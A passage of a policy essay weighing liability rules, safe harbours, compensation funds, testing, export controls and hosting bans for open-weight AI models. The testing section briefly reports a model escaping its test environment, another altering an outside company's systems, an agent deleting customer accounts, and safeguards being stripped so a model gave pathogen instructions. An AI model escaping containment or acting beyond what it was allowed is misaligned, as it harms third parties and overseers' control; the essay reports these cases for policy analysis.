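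Arnold acknowledged that open releases are a major source of innovation and offered two ways to soften the rule. Developers could apply for a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they met certain conditions, or the rule could cover only the largest developers, which would spare universities and hobbyists. However, because American victims may struggle to collect from Chinese companies, the rule could discourage OpenAI from releasing another open model like gpt-oss while barely affecting Z.AI.

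Some users would then switch to a foreign model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) similarly argues that restricting access can push people towards providers and informal channels that nobody supervises.

### Benefits the developer can't charge for

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. This objection applies especially to open-weight models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, downloading a model may be the best way for a hospital or university to adapt advanced AI to local needs without sending its data abroad, but the developer may earn nothing from this use.

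Suppose a company would gain $20 million from publishing a model and other people would gain $150 million. The table compares two levels of expected harm, in millions of dollars. All the figures are invented.

| | Expected harm of 100 | Expected harm of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Net effect on everyone | +70 | −230 |
| Developer's result with no liability | +20, so it publishes | +20, so it publishes |
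| Developer's result under strict liability | −80, so it doesn't publish | −380, so it doesn't publish |
| Developer's result under negligence, if courts weigh all the benefits correctly | +20, so it publishes | −380, so it doesn't publish |

Strict liability rightly stops the more harmful release but also stops the less harmful one, which is worth making. It discourages any release with expected harm above $20 million, although this release would be worthwhile with expected harm of up to $170 million. Complete immunity would let the more harmful release go ahead too. Negligence gives the right result in both columns, but only if courts estimate the public benefit fairly well. If jurors thought that benefit was $50 million, they would wrongly find the less harmful release careless.

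Weil, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, argues that the government should pay for the public benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. In this example, a $150 million subsidy would solve the problem. Under strict liability, the developer would then gain $70 million from the less harmful release and lose $230 million on the other, the same amounts as society as a whole.

But an official would have to estimate the public benefit in advance, and nobody can count the people who run local models. Ramakrishnan also objects that a general subsidy doesn't affect detailed choices about a model's behaviour. Suppose a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm. It will train the model to refuse such questions too often. A subsidy for the whole model doesn't change that, because the developer receives the money either way.

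Ramakrishnan offers vaccines as a counterexample to the view that people who can't pay for the harm an activity causes should stop doing it. Liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market, even though the public gained far more from them than their makers did.

The table assumes that victims can trace all the harm. If they could trace only a tenth of it, strict liability would cost the developer $10 million in one case and $40 million in the other. The developer would then publish the worthwhile model and withhold the harmful one. That is the right result, but it depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Nine-tenths of the losses would also go uncompensated.

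The objection is much weaker for malfunctions. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written rule of strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid it, because a model encouraging suicide is strong evidence that its developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would still rather let jurors infer negligence, which gives the developer a chance to prove that it took reasonable care. The two rules would usually lead to the same result in the teenager's case, so the serious disagreement is about misuse.

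### A narrower rule for dangerous abilities

Strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. The developer of a model that just sends email efficiently would not be strictly liable, even if a criminal used the model to spread malware.

Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. In an online comment, Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Weil expects more argument over whether the risk is high enough.

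Ramakrishnan thinks courts are unlikely to apply this rule to developers, partly because they rarely apply it to those who only sell or distribute dangerous things. Strong hacking abilities will also become harder to call uncommon as more developers publish models that have them.

Weil's examples show why strict liability is hard to apply to distributors. The person who sets off dynamite is strictly liable for the blast, but the company that made it generally isn't. A company that hosts its model is a bit like a tiger's owner, while a developer that publishes weights is more like a breeder who gives tigers away. Giving them away may well be worse, but the traditional rule makes whoever keeps the tiger strictly liable.

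If Congress passed a law that also covered distributors, it would have to decide which model abilities the law would apply to. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ mainly in how much risk they create, and courts already weigh risk in negligence cases.

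Lawmakers could avoid this problem by basing the rule on the size of the harm. For example, strict liability could apply only to incidents that kill many people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That would be easier to administer, but it wouldn't help people harmed in smaller incidents, such as a single patient at a clinic.

### Immunity in exchange for oversight

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits in exchange for voluntary oversight by a private body that the government has authorised. If the body certified that a developer met a high standard of care, people could no longer sue that developer in tort over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own methods.

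The best argument for this is that courts set safety standards poorly. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they create few precedents, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded reaches the victims. Specialists could also examine a model before its release, which is particularly valuable when the developer can't recall the model afterward.

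Ball admits that open weights are a problem for this plan, since developers usually can't monitor how the models are used or guarantee that their safeguards will hold. Ball calls the solution "unclear", but in April 2025 judged that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their added risks. Models have become much better at hacking since then. A certifier could still ask how dangerous a skilled person could make a model by modifying it, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

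The patient would lose the right to sue what may be the only defendant with money. Ball could reply that a certified developer has already met a high standard, so the patient would lose only a claim likely to fail. That is reasonable if certifiers are at least as demanding as juries. Haykel doubts that they would be. Examining SB 813, a 2025 California bill with a similar design, Haykel warns that private certifiers need developers as paying clients and may compete by being lenient. An audit could also be out of date within weeks or months, while published weights remain available for years.

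Haykel describes several narrower shields, which would affect the two running cases very differently:

| Developers are protected from | Teenager's claim | Patient's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims over misuse by users, as Ball proposes | Can continue | Blocked |
| Claims over errors when licensed professionals use the model | Can continue | Can continue |
| Damages above a fixed cap | Can continue, up to the cap | Can continue, up to the cap |
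| Claims by people who agreed to the developer's terms | May be blocked | Can continue |

A claim that is allowed to proceed may still fail for other reasons. The shield against lawsuits by people who agreed to the developer's terms seems fair to bystanders, who agreed to nothing. But for local models, it could block the teenager's fairly strong claim and allow the patient's much weaker one. It should at least not apply to claims by minors.

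*Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, written by Wong for the free-market think tank R Street, suggests that Congress base developers' protection from lawsuits on how risky their models are. Developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools, would get broad protection from claims over other people's misuse. This would reassure a university or start-up that can't afford a long lawsuit. The proposal doesn't specify what protection developers of riskier models would get.

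It is also hard to assign a model to a risk level when anyone can alter it. Ramakrishnan's hypothetical programming teacher is an educational tool, yet it teaches a beginner to steal from a crypto wallet. Congress could base the levels on what a model can do after it is modified, but would have to update them as people found better ways to modify models. Choi would object to any protection from lawsuits that depends on a model's openness.

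Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, has suggested replacing many tort claims with contracts that AI systems would negotiate between developers and business customers. These contracts could include compensation for bystanders. A reader objected that the central question is what an at-fault developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The problem is harder when a model is free to download, because the developer often has no customer to negotiate with.

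### Making whoever runs the model liable

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, even if they weren't careless. One of its examples is a private individual who runs DeepSeek on their own machine. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims, and a court would consider whether the AI had the necessary intent.

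This rule is attractive mainly because it puts responsibility on the party the author thinks can best prevent harm. A company couldn't escape responsibility by choosing an open-weight model, and the victim wouldn't have to work out who trained the model. The rule would clearly help the customers of the bookkeeping firm whose agent deleted their accounts, because they wouldn't have to prove that the firm set up the agent badly.

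It would change almost nothing in the two recurring cases, because the intruder is already liable for the break-in, and the person running the model in the malfunction case is the injured teenager.

The criminal part of the proposal is hard to defend when applied to individuals. One commenter agreed that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills after a bite, but thought it absurd to treat the owner as if they had bitten someone on purpose. The author accepted that the law should be more lenient with individuals. Another commenter pointed out that people could set up a limited company just to run the model. If that company had no assets, the victim might collect nothing.

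Commenters also worried that developers would publish their riskiest weights to pass liability on to users. The author replied that businesses would then prefer a hosted model, because the host would bear the risk. Both could happen. Businesses with assets to protect might move to hosted models, leaving local ones to people with few assets.

Individuals also can't easily judge the risk. Home users can't inspect a model's billions of weights for a dangerous tendency that the developer missed. They can limit an agent's permissions, but negligence law already gives them a reason to do that.

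Insurance wouldn't easily solve this. Suppose each home user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $50 a year, a premium most people could afford. But someone with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is only 10 cents a year. They have little reason to buy insurance or take expensive precautions, and if the harm occurred, most of the victim's loss would go unpaid.

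Strict civil liability makes more sense for businesses that run agents, because these businesses choose what the agent can access, profit from its work and can pass the cost on to customers. Insurance may be difficult to find, however, now that some insurers exclude AI.

### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make it easier to sue developers. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from unsafe designs or missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive a developer's liability and require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits.

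None of these provisions depends on whether the weights are public. The teenager would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, and the disclaimer in an open licence would protect the developer much less. The patient would benefit less, because a model that follows an intruder's instructions may not be defective. It would become easier to sue a Chinese developer, but not necessarily to collect damages.

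Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would limit claims that people can now bring under state law. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes it as offering developers limited liability in exchange for transparency. Haykel explains that developers who published details such as a model's training data, limitations and known failures would be immune from liability for its errors when licensed professionals use it, unless the developers were reckless or fraudulent. The professional would be responsible instead.

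An open-weight developer could meet these conditions fairly easily, because it can publish documents without monitoring anyone. Doctors and lawyers also usually carry professional insurance, so their patients and clients would often have someone to claim against. But Haykel warns that disclosure practices are still inconsistent, so a doctor might rely on incomplete information.

A much broader limit on state law failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, had supported the moratorium because differing state liability rules could hurt small developers. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied that a moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum".

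In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) took a position almost opposite to Ball's. It proposed federal safety duties for large developers but argued that compliance alone should not give them "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It said Congress should override state law only if it passes a strong federal system, and even then only on specific matters such as testing for catastrophic risks, while state negligence claims would continue.

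This would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits too, so the position isn't simply an attack on competitors that publish their weights. It also seems right for the patient, because a certificate wouldn't end the case before the jury heard what the developer knew. The jury could still consider the developer's compliance as evidence of care.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A law could require developers to buy liability insurance before publishing a powerful model, much as drivers need insurance before using the road. This would help victims if the developer later went bankrupt, and insurers might demand better testing. But car insurers set prices using records of millions of accidents, and nobody has comparable records for local models.

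*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare disasters could come to account for most of the expected losses from AI agents. For example, an insurer might expect $10 million a year in ordinary claims and face a 0.1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. That risk adds $100 million to its expected annual losses, ten times the ordinary claims, and the disaster itself would bankrupt most insurers.

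*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. The developer would pay without proof of fault, but only up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, and federal law caps the total. Unlike with open-weight models, however, the government knows where every reactor is and who runs it. If only the developer were liable for an open-weight model, someone who modified it carelessly might escape responsibility.

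A compensation fund would pay victims whether or not anyone was careless. Haykel notes that the American vaccine injury programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Ball cites an estimate that 85% of the programme's money reaches victims, compared with about half in ordinary tort cases.

When Congress created the vaccine injury compensation programme in 1986, it restricted lawsuits against vaccine makers and gave injured people a fund to claim from instead. SB 813 and the RISE Act, as Haykel describes them, protect developers without creating a fund. Haykel suggests giving developers immunity only if they pass an audit and join a compensation scheme. This is the most convincing version of the case for protection, because it establishes who pays the victim.

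It is hard to decide who should pay for the fund. A tax on each dose finances the vaccine programme, but a free model has no sale to tax, and download counts are a poor measure of use. Congress could tax developers' income from hosted models. That would reach companies that also publish weights, but not universities or hobbyists. Joining would probably have to be compulsory. Haykel warns that the safest developers might otherwise stay out, and that those who joined might spend less on safety because the fund would cover the harm.

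A fund only for injuries caused by AI would still require the patient to prove that the intruder had used AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that a public compensation scheme should be limited to AI. A fund for patients harmed by any cyberattack on a healthcare provider would cost more, but it could pay them even if the police never found the intruder's computer.

The fund could then try to recover its money, as the federal oil spill fund does. It would have more time and money than one patient has to look for the intruder, identify the model and sue a careless developer. For malfunctions, Congress could copy the states where no-fault car insurance covers minor injuries but badly injured people can still sue. The teenager could then get medical bills paid quickly without giving up a claim against the developer.

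## What rules are proposed for harms that lawsuits do not prevent?

Safety tests before release could prevent more harm than most later rules, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. No federal law in the United States requires such tests. Export controls and bans on Chinese models do little about a model that someone already has at home. Better defences at clinics, banks and DNA suppliers work whichever model an attacker uses, though they wouldn't help the teenager in the malfunction case.

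The threat of damages makes a developer careful only up to the amount it can pay. Court orders are also less effective once a model's weights are published, because a judge can order a company to switch off a dangerous hosted model but can't have every copy of the weights deleted.

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have therefore proposed rules for several points between the developer and the victim:

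| Rule | Harms from a home machine it could reach | Who would bear the cost | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Hacking and biological misuse; self-harm only if testers look for it | Developers, and users who wait longer for models | Idea; a federal review is voluntary |
| Export controls on published weights | Almost none | Developers and researchers | Idea; the existing rule exempts published weights |
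| Export controls on chips | Harm from future Chinese models, by delaying them | Chipmakers, data centres and Chinese developers | Law |
| Ban on supplying models that fail safety tests | Misuse by people who can't alter a model themselves | Repositories, cloud companies and security testers | Idea |
| List of the AI models in each product | Malfunctions in companies' products | Software companies | Recommendation to Congress |
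| Ban on Chinese models in federal and sensitive work | Malfunctions in that work | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommendation; a related bill covers federal agencies |
| Controls built into chips | Potentially any, but only on new hardware | Everyone who buys a computer | Mostly an idea |
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA | DNA suppliers and their customers | Partly voluntary |
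| Faster software repair | Break-ins | Software makers and their customers | Partly law |

### Testing before release

In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". Testers would look for hacking and biological risks, and for alignment problems, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Amodei welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

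Whether this proposal would cover models run on home machines depends on how "sufficiently capable" is defined. If the law covered only the best current models, it would miss those that fit on a gaming graphics card, which trail the best by six to twelve months. A fixed level of ability would cover them as soon as they reached it. That suits local models better, but officials would have to raise the level as defences improved, or they would have to test every hobbyist's release.

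A common objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This is a weak answer because a provider can withdraw a fine-tuned model that it hosts. It would be better for testers to remove the refusals from a copy of the model before testing it, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

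Testers would also have to check whether a dangerous answer would work. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone, but only experts can judge whether its instructions would work.

MacCarthy's best argument concerns models that misbehave when no criminal is involved. Cybersecurity researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, although it didn't enter anyone else's system. Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test. When MacCarthy wrote in August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version. It would make no sense to test the hosted version, which Meta could switch off, but exempt the version with published weights, which it couldn't.

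Amodei doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it. An article on Just Security, a law and policy website, suggests choosing how to release each model according to its risks. A model might then be safe enough to host, with filters and monitoring, but too dangerous to publish. That seems better than a single pass mark, because hosting and publishing carry different risks.

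Letting the government block a model's release may conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish, so a licensing system would probably have to give developers clear criteria, a quick decision and a right to appeal.

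Amodei acknowledges that testing would also have to cover Chinese developers, and thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks because these threaten it too. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Xi Jinping called in July for more open-source AI, but also for "security and controllability", and the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

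MacCarthy proposes pressuring foreign developers by requiring them to follow American safety rules in order to have access to the American market. This could influence companies with many American customers, but not those with none.

### What American law requires now

The federal government's safety review for advanced models is voluntary and, according to MacCarthy, apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Outsiders can't easily check the details. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) links to the site's report that, in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the government withheld all 30 of its records on the review, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July.

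California goes further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, whether or not the developer publishes their weights. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the law doesn't require a model to pass a test. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

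These laws are unlikely to cover any model that runs on a gaming PC. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a seventeenth of California's threshold. Even Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each token, would have to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is a tenth of California's, but the 27-billion-parameter model would still fall below it.

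SB 53 also concerns catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The teenager's injury and the clinic's break-in are both far below these thresholds.

Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant to the teenager. Since January 2026, the law has required anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to Californians to have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and injured users can sue over violations. It probably covers a company that sells a companion app with a local model inside. It is much less likely to cover a developer that only publishes weights, or the maker of a program that runs any model.

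### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies defended open weights in a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio, which handle much of the process of getting models from developers to home computers, also signed.

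The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the highest prices for every task. They say competition then lowers costs, and customers keep control of their data without depending on one provider. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

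They also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail, where outside researchers cannot see the failure, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

The weakest part of their case is the request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", because by the time a harm from published weights has been demonstrated, the copies that caused it can no longer be withdrawn.

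Willison (2026) pointed out in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic was notably absent from the letter's signatories. Amodei's reply, published three days after the letter, proposed mandatory testing but called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would also do nothing to prevent misuse, since criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate businesses.

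Amodei disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it could take years. This is a good reason to treat biology and hacking separately, since a software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of computers within days, but nobody can deliver a vaccine that fast.

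The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the signatories praised rigorous testing and wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they didn't accept that a government should have the power to stop a release because of test results, which would make mandatory testing effective.

Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest because it sells hosted models. These interests don't show which company is right about biology. Amodei's proposal to settle such questions by testing each model is more convincing than assuming the same answer for all of them.

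### Export controls on models and chips

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends something abroad or gives a foreigner access to it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. Tech Policy Press gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain weights once they are public. It also reports that the department isn't enforcing even the rest of the rule.

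On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their hacking safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

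Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day. The American government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) sees the reversal as a sign that such controls are hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. But GLM-5.2 wasn't a full substitute, since it was months behind the best hosted models at hacking. The episode shows more clearly that the government could get a hosted model's safeguards changed within weeks, a power it did not have over GLM-5.2.

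Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have worked far worse than controls on physical goods. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are the most obvious chokepoint because they are physical, expensive and hard to make.

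Chinese companies had been able to get around existing chip controls by renting computing power abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule extends licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

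The rule can't affect a model that someone has already downloaded. It could delay the next model and the smaller versions of it that fit on a home computer. Amodei supports chip controls mainly to stop authoritarian governments from gaining a military advantage, and mentions reduced misuse by criminals as an indirect benefit. A second Just Security article, from August 2026, accepts that export controls can gain time but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when anyone can build on open weights.

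A delay is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to repair hospital software. It also hurts users with no harmful intentions, including hospitals and universities in poorer countries that rely on free Chinese models.

Amodei also wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of another model's answers. The House chairmen who investigated Chinese models want penalties for it. The companies that signed the July letter accept targeted measures against unlawful copying but defend distillation itself as a normal technique. Small models often depend on it, so a broad ban could make home models worse for every use.

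### Repositories and cloud companies

MacCarthy argues that the government could enforce a ban on dangerous models through the companies that supply them. Most people download weights from a website such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to models rather than on export controls that don't work.

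Critics object that criminals would download the weights somewhere else. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. Governments ban many things that determined criminals can still get, and a ban makes those things harder to find.

A hosting ban works better on large models than on small ones. GLM-5.3 needs a data-centre server, so a ban on hosting it would stop anyone who can't buy such a server from using it. People can pass around a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, as they did with the deepfake models that reappeared on Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. But a ban might have stopped the intruder in the misuse case, who relied on finding a model that somebody else had altered.

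A repository would need a way to recognise banned models after people had renamed or altered them. Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so comparing hashes would miss altered copies. The repository could compare the weights themselves, since those of a lightly altered model usually stay very close to the original's, but this would take computing time. The repository would also need rules for security testers with a good reason to use a banned model.

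### Inventories and bans on Chinese models

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compared Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. The chairmen's November 2026 report makes twelve recommendations, none of which is binding unless Congress or a federal agency adopts it.

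Smalley reports that the chairmen want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluate Chinese models systematically, and build up American alternatives. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

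The list of components would help victims the most of these. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only after an independent developer identified it. A customer injured by such a product could use the list to find out whose model it contained. Software companies would bear the cost, which should be modest for those that already track their components. The list would not help the clinic, because an intruder would not disclose the tools he used.

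A ban on Chinese models would be more expensive. DoorDash told the investigators that it could replace most of the Chinese models it uses almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

The chairmen do have a reason to care about a model's origin. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company could install that code without noticing the flaw. Systematic evaluation could detect this, and would be better applied to every model, since American models can write insecure code too.

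Some of these ideas are already in bills. The No Adversarial AI Act would generally bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that lower AI costs and other benefits reach companies in every sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This is a reasonable argument against a broad ban, but not against an inventory, because a company can list a model and keep using it.

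### Controls in chips and devices

Some researchers want hardware to enforce rules that users could switch off if software enforced them. One design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would add a secure processor to AI chips to check that each use follows agreed rules. A simpler method is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running, so that an outsider can check the statement.

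A gaming card could be designed to run only approved models. It would calculate a hash of a model's weights and refuse to run the model if the hash wasn't on a signed list. This would block the intruder's altered model, but it would also block a copy compressed to save memory or a model that a hospital had fine-tuned on its own records. Whoever kept the list would decide which models everyone could use at home.

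The rule also wouldn't cover any card already in people's computers. An intruder could keep using an old card, or run the model slowly on an ordinary processor.

A developer could instead encrypt its weights so that they work only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to read or change. Conversations could stay on the user's machine, and nobody could train away the model's refusals without breaking the environment's protections. This might suit a companion app for teenagers. However, researchers have repeatedly broken these protections on machines in their possession, and home users have the same physical access. Independent researchers also couldn't study or adapt the model, so it would no longer be open-weight.

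How much privacy users lose depends on what information leaves the machine. A chip that only proves which model it is running reveals fairly little, but one that reports suspicious conversations would remove the main reason many people choose a local model. Apple faced privacy objections in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them. It dropped the plan after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

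An age setting is a milder control. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in 2025, is due to require operating systems to ask for a user's age and share an age range with apps from January 2027. If the program in the malfunction case received the age range, it could switch on a self-harm filter without sending the conversation to anyone. A teenager could lie about their age, but a parent who set up the computer could enter the right one. Hardware controls are better suited to data-centre chips, because there are fewer machines to cover and their owners are mostly companies.

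### Defences that work against any model

Someone planning a biological attack may need made-to-order DNA, whatever AI model they use. Many suppliers already compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. An American framework from 2024 tied this screening to federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. When screening is tied to funding, an attacker can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Requiring all suppliers to screen would cost them money and delay some legitimate research.

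Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that people could use protein-design models to disguise some dangerous sequences from screening software, and that updated software caught most of them. Suppliers run the software, so they can update it even though nobody can update the attacker's model.

Software repair has the same advantage, but it has to be fast, because models such as GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack. Suppose a model needs two days to do this. A clinic that takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 28 days, while one that installs it within a day is safe from that attack.

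In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta, members of Congress urged federal agencies to prepare for the flaws that AI discovers and to respond quickly when models gain important new abilities. American law already requires healthcare providers to protect electronic records. In January 2025 the federal health department proposed stricter rules, including a 15-day limit for fixing critical flaws. A clinic that took the full 15 days would still be exposed to the attacker in this example for 13 days.

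Small clinics may need help to improve their security. They often can't install an update immediately because it might stop a medical device or records system from working, and they have few staff to test it. Software makers could take on more of this work by testing updates with common medical systems and installing them automatically. The government could pay for shared security teams, which would also protect clinics from criminals who use hosted models or no AI at all.

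Some attacks will still succeed, so the health department also proposed that providers have written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. In the misuse case, that could have shortened the delay in the patient's treatment even if nobody identified the intruder or his model.
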